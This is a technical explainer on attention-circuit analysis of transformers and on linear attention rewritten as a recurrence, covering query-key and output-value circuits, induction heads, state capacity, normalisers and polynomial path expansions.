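# Linear attention as a recurrence, and attention-circuit analysis of state-space models

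## What attention-circuit analysis takes apart, and what a recurrent model stores

Attention-circuit analysis uses the weights of a trained language model to work out what its attention heads do. In a transformer, the design behind most large language models, attention heads carry information from one place in a text to another. The analysis describes each head by two matrices. The query-key circuit determines where the head reads, and the output-value circuit determines what it passes on from there. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) gave the method its present form. The paper is part of mechanistic interpretability, the effort to reverse-engineer the computation inside neural networks.

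Recurrent language models, such as Mamba-2 and RWKV, have no attention heads of this sort. They compress the text so far into a fixed-size block of numbers, which they update at every step. Attention without its softmax operation is called linear attention, and the layers of some recurrent models compute it in a different order. This similarity makes it reasonable to try the transformer analysis on recurrent models, and it also helps locate where the analysis stops working.

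### The residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and predicts the next token from those before it. A transformer first turns each token into a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers. Each layer then computes something from these vectors and adds the result back to them. The running total at position t is called the residual stream, written here as x_t. It does no processing itself. At any depth, it is the original token vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, which is why Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel between layers.

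Layers read from the stream and write to it by matrix multiplication. The product of an early layer's write matrix and a later layer's read matrix therefore shows how much of the early layer's output the later layer picks up, however many layers lie between them. This holds only up to a factor that varies from token to token, because real models also rescale the stream before each read (layer normalization). The stream's individual coordinates have no particular meaning, because rotating the stream along with every matrix that touches it leaves the model's behavior unchanged.

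### One head, two products

An attention head works with much shorter vectors, often of 64 or 128 numbers. At position t it computes a query q_t = W_Q x_t, and at every position j up to and including t it has a key k_j = W_K x_j and a value v_j = W_V x_j. The score for reading position j from position t is the dot product of q_t and k_j. The softmax exponentiates these scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which gives positive weights A_tj that add up to one. The weights for all positions form the attention pattern. The head averages the values using the weights for position t, and a matrix W_O maps the average back into the residual stream.

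Put the definitions of q, k and v into those steps and the four matrices collapse into two products:

score of j for t = x_t^T (W_Q^T W_K) x_j

output at t = sum over j ≤ t of A_tj (W_O W_V) x_j

W_Q^T W_K is the query-key circuit and W_O W_V is the output-value circuit. These two products describe the head without separate queries, keys and values. McCormick (2025) calls the vector W_O W_V x_j a message. It is what position j contributes if the head attends to it, and it is the same whichever position attends to j.

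Nobody would run a model using the full circuit matrices. In most of the small models that Elhage and colleagues trained, 12 heads of 64 dimensions share a stream of 768, so each circuit is a 768 by 768 matrix with a rank of at most 64. This rank limit matters because allowing an arbitrary matrix of that size would define a different class of models, as *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) points out for the query-key product.

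It is still useful to work with the products because the separate matrices are partly arbitrary. Li and Shen (2026) show this in *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers*. For any invertible matrix M of the head's own size, replacing W_Q with M W_Q and W_K with (M^-1)^T W_K leaves every score unchanged, because M cancels. The same kind of change works between W_V and W_O. Rotations are the simplest case. So a claim such as "the third coordinate of this head's keys responds to plurals" describes only one way of writing the model down, and there is an equivalent model in which the third coordinate does something else.

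Ignoring this can greatly change the results of an analysis. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, multiplied a head's W_Q by a constant and divided its W_K by the same constant, which changes no prediction, and then ranked heads by the size of their gradients to decide which ones to remove. The rescaling changed the rankings. In the largest of 14 such comparisons, two versions of one sentiment classifier made identical predictions, but their lists of 22 heads to remove differed in four places. After the removal, one version scored 50.92% and the other 94.84%.

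Many current models represent word order with rotary position embeddings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on its position. This complicates the query-key product, because a rotation that depends on the distance between t and j remains between W_Q^T and W_K. The head therefore has, in effect, one query-key matrix per distance. The remaining rotation also limits which M one may use, although plain rescaling of the kind Kim tested still works. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) constructs a single matrix per head that, under mild assumptions about rank, gives the correct attention despite rotary positions and bias terms. The output-value matrix, by contrast, is already the same at every distance, as *RoVE* (2026) notes before proposing a design that rotates the values as well and so loses this property.

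### Holding the pattern fixed

A head is nonlinear only in how it computes its attention pattern. If the pattern A is fixed, the output is a weighted sum of stream vectors multiplied by a constant matrix, so it is linear in the stream. Elhage and colleagues use this by running the model once to record every attention pattern, then running it again with those patterns fixed. If the model has only attention layers, the second run is a linear function of the input tokens (layer normalization aside). One can then expand this function into a sum of paths from input to output and study each path separately.

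In a one-layer model, each circuit can be multiplied by the matrices that convert tokens into vectors and vectors into predictions. The result is a table with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary, about 50,000 of each. The query-key table gives the score of each earlier token for each current one. The output-value table gives the next tokens that become likelier when the head reads an earlier token. In one such model, Elhage and colleagues classed 10 of the 12 heads as copying heads, which mostly raise the probability of the token they read. They classed a head this way if the eigenvalues of its output-value table were mainly positive. They regard this as strong evidence of copying but not proof, since a matrix with positive eigenvalues can still lower the probability of some tokens the head reads.

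The split also predicts mistakes, which I would count in its favour if the mistakes occur, and they do.

A head that attends to "keep" and makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely, because its output-value table depends only on "keep", not on "in" or "at". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their models' weights.

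### Composition and the induction head

In a two-layer model, a head in the second layer can read what a head in the first layer wrote, and the effect depends on which matrix it reads through. If the first head's output enters through W_V, the later head passes on information that the first head had already moved. The pair then acts like one additional head, whose attention pattern is the product of the two heads' patterns and whose output-value circuit is the product of their output-value circuits. If the output enters through W_Q or W_K, it changes where the later head reads, and the pair does not reduce to a single head in this way. Elhage and colleagues call these cases V-, Q- and K-composition. They measure K-composition by multiplying the later head's query-key circuit by the earlier head's output-value circuit and comparing the size of the product with the sizes of the two factors.

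The best-known use of composition is the induction head, which continues a sequence that has occurred before. If the text runs A B … A and the model has just reached the second A, it uses two heads to predict B.

The previous-token step happens in layer one. At the position of B, a head reads from the previous position and writes a vector derived from A into the residual stream. The position of B then holds information about both tokens.

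The matching step happens in layer two. The induction head forms a query from the second A and compares it with the keys at all earlier positions. W_K picks up the trace as well as the token, so the key at B carries the information that A came before. If B stands at position j, and primes mark the matrices of the first-layer head, the part of the score that does the work is

x_t^T (W_Q^T W_K) (W_O' W_V') x_(j-1)

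This is large when the token at t is the same as the token at j-1, provided the product of the two circuits in the middle matches each token with itself. The head therefore reads B, and its output-value circuit copies what it reads, so B becomes a more likely prediction. A one-layer softmax model of this kind cannot do this, because its key at B contains no information about the previous token.

Elhage and colleagues checked this account on random tokens repeated three times, so that the statistics of English could not help, and the heads still attended to the right places. The weights also supported this account, since both the matching product and the copying circuit in the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues. A bug in their code had hidden some of the composition in the two-layer model. The figure, corrected after publication, shows that two of the induction heads also draw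 on a head that attends to the last several tokens, though the previous-token head remains as important as before.

Reading weights becomes much harder in larger models, partly because of their MLP layers, which process each position separately and hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, therefore defined induction heads by behaviour. On a repeated random sequence, the head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching) and raise that token's probability (copying). They studied 34 transformers and removed single heads more than 50,000 times. They report strong causal evidence that induction heads account for most of the improvement in prediction from added context in small attention-only models, but only correlational evidence for this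 in large models.

### The state and the cache

When a transformer generates text, each new query is compared with every earlier key, and the head uses the results to average the earlier values. The model therefore saves all past keys and values in a key-value cache. It can discard old queries because each is used only at its own step, as the teaching page *Chapter 5 · Multi-head & GQA* explains. The cache size per layer is 2 × heads × head dimension × tokens, so it grows with the length of the text.

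A recurrent layer keeps a matrix S_t for each head, the state, and updates it once per token. In a simple version the update is

S_t = a_t S_(t-1) + v_t k_t^T

and the output is W_O S_t q_t. The factor a_t, usually between 0 and 1, shrinks what the state already holds. The term v_t k_t^T is a matrix which, multiplied by a query q, returns v_t scaled by the dot product of k_t and q. So this layer still has queries, keys and values, and a query that resembles an old key still tends to bring back the value that went with it. But the layer does not keep the old key and value as separate items. Only their contribution to a sum remains, mixed with the contributions of all the other tokens.

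With a head dimension of 64, a square state has 4,096 numbers, as many as the keys and values of 32 tokens. The key-value cache is therefore 64 times as large as the state at 2,048 tokens, the context length of the small models above, and 1,000 times as large at 32,000 tokens.

Recurrent models have trouble copying text and recalling which value went with which key. In *Who Asks, Who Answers*, Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026) note that researchers commonly blame the fixed-size state. Several developers have responded with hybrid models, which interleave recurrent layers with a few softmax-attention layers. Zeng and colleagues count three recurrent layers for every softmax layer in Qwen3.5, and four softmax layers out of 40 in the IBM Granite-4.0-H models they examined. Nemotron-H and Kimi Linear are also hybrids. The recurrent layers matter even for retrieval. When Zeng and colleagues removed only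 the first recurrent layer and kept every softmax layer, accuracy at retrieving a value from a list in the prompt fell to 0.05 or less.

Elhage and colleagues developed their analysis on softmax heads, in models of at most two layers. In Granite-4.0-H it applies directly to a tenth of the layers. The remaining layers also have matrices in the roles of W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O, which can be multiplied in the same pairs. But it is unclear what the resulting query-key and output-value circuits would mean without a stored attention pattern. A softmax head computes a row of weights over past positions, which a researcher can record, inspect and hold fixed, whereas a recurrent layer updates its state without computing such a row.

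## Linear attention rewritten as a recurrence

For one family of recurrent layers, a researcher can still write down that row of weights. The layer never computes the row, but its output is exactly what attention with those weights would produce. In *Transformers are RNNs*, Katharopoulos, Vyas and colleagues (2020) started with an attention head, replaced the exponential in its softmax with a simpler function, and showed that the result can be computed as a recurrence.

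### Moving the query out of the sum

Written out in full, the average that a softmax head computes before applying W_O is

o_t = [sum over j ≤ t of exp(q_t · k_j) v_j] / [sum over j ≤ t of exp(q_t · k_j)]

(Most models also divide each dot product by the square root of the head dimension, a constant that W_Q can absorb.) The exponential serves here as a measure of similarity between query and key. Any function that never goes negative could take its place, and the head would still compute a weighted average. Katharopoulos and colleagues pick functions of the form

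sim(q, k) = φ(q) · φ(k)

where the feature map φ turns a vector of d_k numbers into a vector of m numbers. The important restriction is that φ processes the query and the key separately, so that the two meet only in a dot product.

Each term of the numerator is now a number, φ(q_t) · φ(k_j), times the vector v_j. The same term can take the form v_j φ(k_j)^T φ(q_t), and because matrix multiplication is associative, one may multiply the first two factors first. The last factor is the same for every j, so it comes out of the sum:

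numerator = [sum over j ≤ t of v_j φ(k_j)^T] φ(q_t)

denominator = [sum over j ≤ t of φ(k_j)] · φ(q_t)

Neither bracket contains the query. Both gain one term per token, so the layer can keep them as running totals that start from zero:

S_t = S_(t-1) + v_t φ(k_t)^T

z_t = z_(t-1) + φ(k_t)

o_t = S_t φ(q_t) / (z_t · φ(q_t))

S_t is the state from the previous section, with the decay factor a_t fixed at 1 and the keys passed through φ. The vector z_t is the normaliser, which supplies the denominator. *Fast Weight Attention for Continual Learning* (Zhang, Ta and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for exact equality: both totals start at zero, the denominator is not zero, and it does not include the small constant that many implementations add for numerical safety.

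The attention form computes a score for every pair of positions, so its work grows with the square of the text's length. The recurrence does the same amount of work at every token. When Katharopoulos and colleagues generated images of handwritten digits pixel by pixel, the linear model produced 142.8 images per second and the softmax model 0.45, although the latter did not cache its keys and values.

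For φ they used elu(x) + 1, applied to each coordinate, which equals x + 1 when x is positive and e^x when it is negative. All features, and therefore all weights, are positive. They preferred it to the simpler ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, because ReLU's gradient is also zero there, so training could not adjust those coordinates.

### Why the exponential needs an infinite state

Softmax attention resists this regrouping because exp(q · k) does not split into finitely many features. Its Taylor series is

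exp(q · k) = 1 + q · k + (q · k)²/2 + (q · k)³/6 + …

The second term is a plain dot product. The third is a dot product between longer vectors, one listing every product of two coordinates of q and the other every product of two coordinates of k. Each vector has d_k² entries, and the n-th power needs d_k^n. *On the Expressiveness of Softmax Attention* (Mongaras and Larson, 2025) uses this to write the softmax numerator as an infinite sum of recurrences, one for each power, each with its own state. With 64-dimensional keys and values, the state has 4,096 numbers for the first power, 262,144 for the second, and about 16.8 million for the third. Merging duplicates (the product of coordinates 1 and 2 is the same as that of 2 and 1) makes these states smaller, but they still grow roughly as a power of the head dimension, as *2Mamba2Furious* (2026) also notes.

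No feature map φ with m features can exactly reproduce the exponential scores when more than m distinct vectors are used as both queries and keys. The matrix of scores computed with φ has rank at most m, however many queries and keys there are, while the matrix of exponential scores among N distinct vectors always has rank N. A key-value cache avoids this limit by growing with the text.

One can instead keep only some of the powers. A similarity of (q · k)² has an exact feature map with d_k² features. Katharopoulos and colleagues calculate that the recurrence then takes less computation than ordinary attention once the text is longer than d_k² tokens, or 4,096 for a 64-dimensional head. How well a truncated series approximates softmax depends on the size of the scores. At a score of 5, the exponential is about 148, while the first two terms of the series give 6 and the terms up to the tenth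 power give 146.

Mongaras and Larson tested truncation in language models of about 300 million parameters and found a negligible difference from softmax once they included powers up to the tenth. They describe linear attention as a first-order approximation of softmax. This description fits a layer with no feature map, which keeps only the q · k term, but it fits elu(x) + 1 less well because that function doesn't appear in the series. When they added higher powers to an elu + 1 or ReLU layer, predictions improved but remained worse than softmax's, even at the tenth power.

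### The same answer by two routes

As a small example of the regrouping, suppose φ leaves vectors unchanged, ignore the denominator, and take three tokens whose values are single numbers. The state is then one row of two numbers, and the query at the third token is (1, 0).

| Token | Key | Value | Key · query | Contribution to the output | State after the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2 | (2, 0) |
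| 2 | (0, 1) | 5 | 0 | 0 | (2, 5) |
| 3 | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 | (3, 5) |

The attention route adds up the contributions and gets 3. The recurrent route doesn't use those columns. It takes the dot product of the final state (3, 5) and the query, which is also 3. To include the denominator, both routes divide by the dot product of the normaliser (2, 1) and the query, which is 2, and return 1.5. A softmax head with the same keys, values and query would return about 2.04.

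The first entry of the state is the sum of two values, 2 and 1, written under the same key. Values of 3 and 0, or of −4 and 7, would have left the same state, so no later query can recover which two values were written or in what order.

A softmax head would not separate these two values in its output either, because identical keys receive identical weights. But its cache would still hold 2 and 1 as separate entries at known positions, where a researcher could inspect or change either one. If the keys differed even slightly, the softmax head could also read one value without the other.

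### The state as a set of fast weights

Multiplying the state by a query is the same operation as passing the query through a linear layer whose weight matrix is S_t. *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that linear attention is formally equivalent to the fast weight programmer, a design from the early 1990s in which one neural network changes the weights of another while it processes its input. Gradient descent sets the first network's weights, called slow weights, during training. In a linear attention head, these are W_Q, W_K and W_V. The second network's weights, or fast weights, are the entries of S_t, which change with every token.

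Each token adds the outer product v_t k_t^T to the fast weights. This is a matrix whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th coordinate of the value v_t times the b-th coordinate of the key k_t. The connection between these updates and attention predates the linear transformer. *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* (2022) credits Ba and colleagues with showing in 2016 that attention without a normaliser is equivalent to the fast weights of the 1990s.

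Someone studying a trained model can read W_K and W_V, which determine how any token writes to the state, from the weight files. S_t is the result of all the writes in one particular text, so it must be recorded while the model runs.

Each write is independent of the state's contents. Zhang and colleagues show that the write is a step of gradient descent on a simple objective that rewards a large dot product between v_t and S k_t, the vector that the state returns for the current key. The gradient of this dot product with respect to S is v_t k_t^T, which does not depend on S. A layer that already returns the right value for a key will therefore add the value again (the delta rule changes this). The layer also removes nothing. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026) point out in *Gated DeltaNet-2* that old associations stay in the state until later additions happen to obscure them.

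### Interference and capacity

Suppose that a layer has stored several key-value pairs and now receives a query equal to one of the keys, k_i. The state returns

S k_i = (k_i · k_i) v_i + sum over j ≠ i of (k_j · k_i) v_j

The first term is the value paired with k_i. The rest is interference, which vanishes for arbitrary values only if every other key is orthogonal to k_i. At most d_k nonzero vectors can be mutually orthogonal in d_k dimensions, so a head with 64 key dimensions can store 64 pairs without interference, and a 65th key must overlap with at least one of the others. With a feature map, the limit is m instead of d_k. Features from elu(x) + 1 are always positive, so their dot products are also positive and the interference can be small but can't be removed entirely.

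Keys that point in random directions do far worse than orthogonal ones. In 64 dimensions, the dot product of two random unit vectors typically has a magnitude of about 1/8, so the interference from 64 other key-value pairs is about as large as the value being retrieved. Training can spread the keys out better. When Schlag and colleagues trained a linear attention layer with 64 key dimensions on a retrieval task, errors began at around 60 associations, close to the theoretical limit.

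Even when keys overlap, each value can be recovered exactly by some query, though not always by its own key, as long as no key is a weighted sum of the others. With more than d_k keys, not every value can be recovered this way. Changing the third key in the earlier example from (1, 0) to (0.8, 0.6) makes all three keys different, but the head has only two dimensions. The final state is then (2.8, 5.6). Values of 2.8, 5.6 and 0 would produce the same state under these keys, so the state is not enough to determine which values the text contained.

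If the query is fifty times longer, (50, 0), a softmax head's scores for the three keys are 50, 0 and 40. The exponential turns the gap between 50 and 40 into a ratio of about 22,000 to 1, so the head returns 2 almost exactly. With the same query, the linear layer returns 140, fifty times the old mixture of 2.8. With a normaliser, the factor of fifty cancels and the layer returns 1.56 whatever the query's length. Lengthening the query therefore lets softmax pick out one key among similar ones, but leaves the proportions of the mixture in a linear read unchanged.

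### What the equivalence covers

The derivation shows that two orders of computation give the same output for the same linear attention layer, apart from rounding. Implementations often combine them. In the training schedule that Hatamizadeh and colleagues describe, the layer splits the text into chunks, computes ordinary masked attention inside each chunk, and passes only the state from one chunk to the next. A researcher who has recorded the queries and keys can also compute the table of weights φ(q_t) · φ(k_j) afterward and study it, even though the model never built that table.

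The derivation does not show that a trained softmax transformer behaves like a linear one, though the title *Transformers are RNNs* can suggest this. Katharopoulos and colleagues note that their recurrent form covers softmax "in theory", but the state would have to be infinite. Their experiments compare linear and softmax models trained separately. On handwritten digits, the linear model came close to softmax, at 0.644 bits per dimension against 0.621 (lower is better). It did much worse than softmax in speech recognition, with a phoneme error rate of 8.08 against 5.12.

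Qin, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Devil in Linear Transformer*, found a similar gap in text. A model with elu + 1 attention in every layer reached a perplexity of 4.98 (lower is better). Using softmax attention in the later layers reduced this to 3.90, and using it in the early layers instead reduced it to 3.76. Softmax attention concentrated its weights on nearby tokens, while linear attention spread them widely even in early layers. This may explain why softmax helped more in the early layers, although the comparison does not isolate the cause.

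Converting an existing model is perhaps the most direct test of whether softmax and linear attention layers are interchangeable, because if they were, copying the weights across would be enough. Lan, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Morphing into Hybrid Attention Models*, needed much more than that to convert models of the Qwen3 series. They trained a linear replacement for every softmax layer to match the original layer's output, selected some layers to keep as softmax, and then trained the resulting hybrid further, first to imitate the original model's predictions and then on long texts.

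### Dropping the normaliser

Many later layers omit z_t and return S_t φ(q_t) directly. Qin and colleagues argue that normalizing by z_t makes training unstable because the gradient has no upper limit. Linear attention divides each score by the sum of the scores without exponentiating them first, so when the sum is close to zero, a tiny change in one score can change the weights greatly. For example, two scores of 0.001 give weights of one half each, and raising the first score to 0.002 changes the weights to two thirds and one third. In softmax attention, a small change in one score changes any weight by at most a quarter of that amount, so the same increase would change the weights by only 0.00025.

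However, simply deleting the denominator is worse. In the same paper, this raised perplexity from 4.98 to 797 because nothing then limited the size of the output. Schlag and colleagues also got a perplexity above 1,600 when they removed the denominator from a plain linear transformer, though removing it helped their delta-rule model.

Qin and colleagues solved the problem by normalising the output instead. They used RMSNorm, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned constant. Perplexity was 4.94, slightly better than with the original denominator, and gradients varied less during training than in the softmax model. *Ghost in the Kernel* (2026) still justifies the change with their argument.

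Other layers control the size of the state directly. Zhang and colleagues note that many state-space layers rely on decay, or on a factor that scales each write. This may be why *ReGLA* (2025) can cite work in which removing the sum did no harm, which appears to conflict with the failures above. *ReGLA* also reports that normalizing the output still helped when the feature map already bounded the dot products, and conjectures that the variance of the layer's output depends on the input length.

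The denominator does not seem to explain softmax attention's strong performance. Mongaras and Larson kept the exponential but replaced the denominator with the L2 norm of the output vector, and the training curve matched softmax's precisely. Replacing the exponential with a ReLU feature map made the model significantly worse, even with the same output normalization.

Fixing the scale does not solve every problem with long inputs. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) found that, in models that learn from tables of data, the size of the state drifted as the context grew, with or without the denominator. Rescaling the state to a constant size barely affected performance. The state's direction also drifted, most strongly in the deeper layers.

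Without the denominator, the weights φ(q_t) · φ(k_j) need not be positive or add up to one. A position with a negative weight contributes its value with the sign reversed. RMSNorm divides the whole output by a single number, which preserves the proportions between positions, but that number depends on everything the head has just read. While a softmax weight of 0.3 always means 30% of an average, a weight of 0.3 in these layers could dominate the output or be negligible, depending on the other weights and the values.

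## The query-key and output-value matrices of a linear attention head

The simplest linear attention head has no feature map, normaliser or decay. Its state S_t is the sum of v_j k_j^T over the tokens so far, and its output is W_O S_t q_t. Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Read Everything*, describe omitting the feature map and normaliser as the most common choice in modern variants, although most of those variants also change how the state is updated. In the simplest head, the query-key and output-value circuits of the transformer analysis reappear as fixed matrices.

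### The head in one formula

The derivation starts from the sum that *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners* (2024) also uses, restricted here to positions up to t:

output at t = W_O [sum over j ≤ t of (k_j · q_t) v_j]

Regrouping each term as in the previous section and substituting the definitions of q, k and v gives

output at t = sum over j ≤ t of W_O W_V x_j x_j^T W_K^T W_Q x_t

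Only the middle part, x_j x_j^T, depends on j. Everything else comes out of the sum:

output at t = (W_O W_V) G_t (W_K^T W_Q) x_t

G_t = sum over j ≤ t of x_j x_j^T

When the formula is read from right to left, the current token's vector passes through the query-key circuit (transposed because the formula starts from the query), then G_t, then the output-value circuit. The two circuits are the same for every text, so all of the head's information about the context is in G_t.

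This is elementary algebra. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (Henry, Marchetti and Kohn, 2024) gives the same product for a head that attends to the whole text at once. Theorists who study how models learn from examples in a prompt often start with the matrices already merged. *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* (2023) uses one matrix for the key and query weights and another for the value and output weights, and *Exact Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning in Linear Transformers* (2025) also divides G_t by the number of tokens.

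The layer never stores G_t. It stores S_t = W_V G_t W_K^T, which is much smaller. With a residual stream of 768 dimensions, G_t has 295,296 distinct entries (it is symmetric), while the state of a 64-dimensional head has 4,096. But a researcher who has recorded the residual stream can compute G_t, and needs to do so only once per layer because all the heads share it. (With decay, older tokens would count for less in the sum, possibly at a different rate in each head.)

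### What G_t leaves out

Each entry of G_t is the product of two stream coordinates, summed over the tokens. Different texts can give the same G_t. In two dimensions, for example, the token vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the identity matrix, and so do (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, −0.6). If the rest of the text is the same, no linear head in the layer can distinguish these two pairs, whatever its weights. A linear head also can't distinguish x_j from −x_j, because the key and the value both change sign, which leaves their product unchanged. A softmax head generally can make both distinctions. Neither kind of head can recover the order of the earlier tokens unless their vectors carry information about position.

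*Learning Linear Attention in Polynomial Time* (2024) shows that each output coordinate of such a layer, with any number of heads, is a weighted sum of products of one entry of G_t and one coordinate of x_t. Some of these products are duplicates because G_t is symmetric. Two layers compute the same function exactly when their weights agree after the duplicates are merged.

Different sets of heads can produce the same weights. Write A for W_K^T W_Q and V for W_O W_V, and take two heads with matrices (A_1, V_1) and (A_2, V_2). Replace them with heads that have the matrices

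((A_1 + A_2)/2, V_1 + V_2) and ((A_1 − A_2)/2, V_1 − V_2)

The cross terms cancel, leaving the layer's output unchanged for every input. The new heads usually need twice the head dimension, so a fixed head size rules out many such replacements. Still, the layer's function alone does not determine what each head computes.

Henry and colleagues prove that a single head's function determines both circuits up to one constant, since multiplying A by any nonzero λ and dividing V by λ leaves the function unchanged. The only exceptions are heads whose output is always zero and heads in which both matrices have rank one. A rank-one head matches on one direction of the stream and moves another, and because G_t is symmetric, swapping the two directions leaves the output unchanged. They also show that the circuits in a single softmax layer are almost always unique, with no free constant.

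### Signed scores

The constant λ can be −1, which reverses the sign of both circuits without changing the head's output. This undermines the copying test from the transformer analysis, which relies on the signs of the output-value table's eigenvalues, because the same linear head can pass or fail depending on how its matrices are written. If a token's score is negative, an output-value circuit with negative eigenvalues makes that token more likely, so one has to check the signs of the two circuits together. The problem does not arise with softmax attention, because its weights are always positive.

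Signed scores also let one head subtract one token's message from another's, which a single softmax head cannot do. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) reports that transformers still trained effectively when some attention scores were negative and the scores in a row did not sum to one.

Without a normaliser, each token's contribution depends only on that token and the current one. In a one-layer linear model, the effect of an earlier token on a possible next token is an entry of the query-key table multiplied by an entry of the output-value table, and adding other tokens to the text does not change this product. In a softmax model, every added token enlarges the denominator and reduces the weight of all the others.

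This also removes a difficulty that Elhage and colleagues describe for softmax heads, where query-key entries can't be compared between different queries. In a linear head, a score of 2 always contributes twice as much of the message as a score of 1, whichever query produced it. But the absolute size of the scores also matters in a linear head. A softmax head responds only to differences between a query's scores, so adding 5 to all of them has no effect. In a linear head, the same change adds five times the sum of all past messages to the output.

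### Expanding paths without freezing a pattern

The linear head's output is a polynomial of degree three in the token vectors, since each term contains x_j twice and x_t once. If a second layer takes this output as input, the degree can reach nine, and the maximum degree triples with each further layer.

The output of a softmax model splits into a sum of paths only when its attention patterns are frozen, as described earlier. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) cautions that the full expansion is "not technically true as written", because softmax does not act on each term separately. In a linear model without layer normalisation, the full expansion is exact, including the paths that determine where a head attends.

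Take one head in each of two layers. The residual stream enters the second head in three places: as the key at position j, as the value at position j, and as the query at position t. In each place it is the original token vector plus the first head's output. Multiplying this out gives eight terms, one of degree three, three of degree five, three of degree seven and one of degree nine. They cover Q-, K- and V-composition separately and in every combination. With primes marking the first-layer head, the term of degree nine is a sum over positions a, b, c and j of

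V V' x_a (x_a^T A' x_j) (x_j^T A'^T x_b) (x_b^T V'^T A V' x_c) (x_c^T A' x_t)

Everything in parentheses is a number. The product V'^T A V' places the second head's query-key circuit between two copies of the first head's output-value circuit, so it measures how strongly the second head matches what the first head wrote at two positions. Henry and colleagues give the general formula, in which the highest-order term after L layers passes through (3^L − 1)/2 context positions. That is 1, 4 and 13 positions for one, two and three layers.

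The number of terms soon becomes unmanageable as layers are added. In a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer, a softmax expansion with frozen patterns has 13 × 13 = 169 paths, while the linear expansion has 13 + 12 × 13³ = 26,377, without counting positions separately. With a third layer, the counts rise to 2,197 and about 220 trillion.

One way to use the polynomial without listing its terms is to reason about its degree. *When and How Unlabeled Data Provably Improve In-Context Learning* (2025) uses the degree's rapid growth to show that a linear attention model needs only about log K layers to represent certain polynomials of degree K. *Executing Causal Structure Learning with Linear-Attention Transformers* (2026) bounds this growth to show that D layers of its networks cannot exactly compute a polynomial of degree higher than 6^D, because each attention step at most triples the degree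 and the next step at most doubles it.

In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) use the polynomial form to compare whole models from their weights, one layer at a time. The attention in their models multiplies two linear attention patterns entry by entry, which makes each layer a polynomial of degree five. In one test, they trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond as a 9. Their measure detected the change and traced it to class 9 without any input images, while comparing the models' behaviour on clean images did not reveal it.

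Models of this kind appear to be usable, at least at moderate size. In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs trained language models of about 500 million parameters and found that the polynomial versions needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss. After allowing for differences in speed and parameter count, Riggs estimates that they are somewhere between 15% worse and 10% better than softmax. Smaller models did much worse, possibly because Riggs used training settings that others had tuned for softmax.

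### One match among many distractors

In transformer analysis, a query-key circuit that scores one token much higher than the others is good evidence that the head reads that token, but it is weaker evidence in a linear head. Suppose the matching token scores 1 and ten distractors score 0.2 each. In a linear head, the distractors' scores add up to 2, so the match gets a third of the total weight. In a softmax head with the same scores multiplied by 10, the match gets 99.7%.

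| Distractors | Match's share, linear | Match's share, softmax | Match's share, softmax with scores × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 33% | 18% | 99.7% |
| 100 | 4.8% | 2.2% | 96.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.2% | 74.9% |

Without the factor of 10, softmax concentrates even less than the linear head. But W_Q and W_K can grow during training, and larger scores sharpen only the softmax head, as the lengthened query showed earlier. *Rectifying Magnitude Neglect in Linear Attention* (2025) tested the importance of scale in a small image model by giving all queries the same length. Softmax attention then became much smoother and less local, and resembled linear attention.

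A softmax head can therefore read the match when a linear head with the same query-key matrix does not. For example, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 one-layer softmax models to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The attention scores rose by 1.236 on average when a number increased by one, so each number received about 3.44 times as much attention as the number just below it. The output-value circuit then copied whatever the head attended to. A linear head with the same spacing, and a score of zero for the number 0, would give 63 a score of 77.9 and 62 a score of 76.6, so it would return an almost even mixture of the two.

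The output depends on the directions of the messages as well as their weights, because the messages are vectors and can partly cancel. Suppose every message has length 1. If the ten distractors' messages point in unrelated directions, their weighted sum typically has a length of about 0.6, so the match, which contributes a vector of length 1, is still the largest part of the output. With 100 distractors, the sum has a length of about 2, and the match is no longer dominant. If the distractors' messages all point the same way, ten are enough to outweigh the match. Determining what a linear head reads therefore requires both circuits and a typical G_t, which means running the model on text.

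*Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) analyses a prediction task in which only one token in the sequence matters. As the sequence grows, the error of the best linear head approaches that of a predictor that ignores the input, while softmax attention can predict perfectly at any length. The paper attributes the linear head's failure to poor normalisation. Qin and colleagues call the spreading of weight over many tokens "attention dilution".

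Le and colleagues tried to reduce this dilution by changing the query. They hid an unusual sentence among about 120 ordinary ones and recorded the keys in a softmax model and in Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent model. In every layer of both models, the 16 directions along which keys varied most captured less of the keys of the unusual sentence's distinctive tokens than of the keys from the ordinary sentences. Their method therefore shrinks the query along the directions in which past keys vary. It lowered the perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter gated linear attention model on Wikipedia text by 1.88, to 16.92.

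This gain comes at a cost to circuit analysis. The matrix that scores x_j against x_t changes from W_K^T W_Q to

W_K^T (I − λ_t Σ_t) W_Q

where Σ_t is the covariance of the keys so far and λ_t is a number between 0 and 1 computed from the query. It now depends on the text, so no fixed query-key circuit remains.

### Adding a feature map or a normaliser

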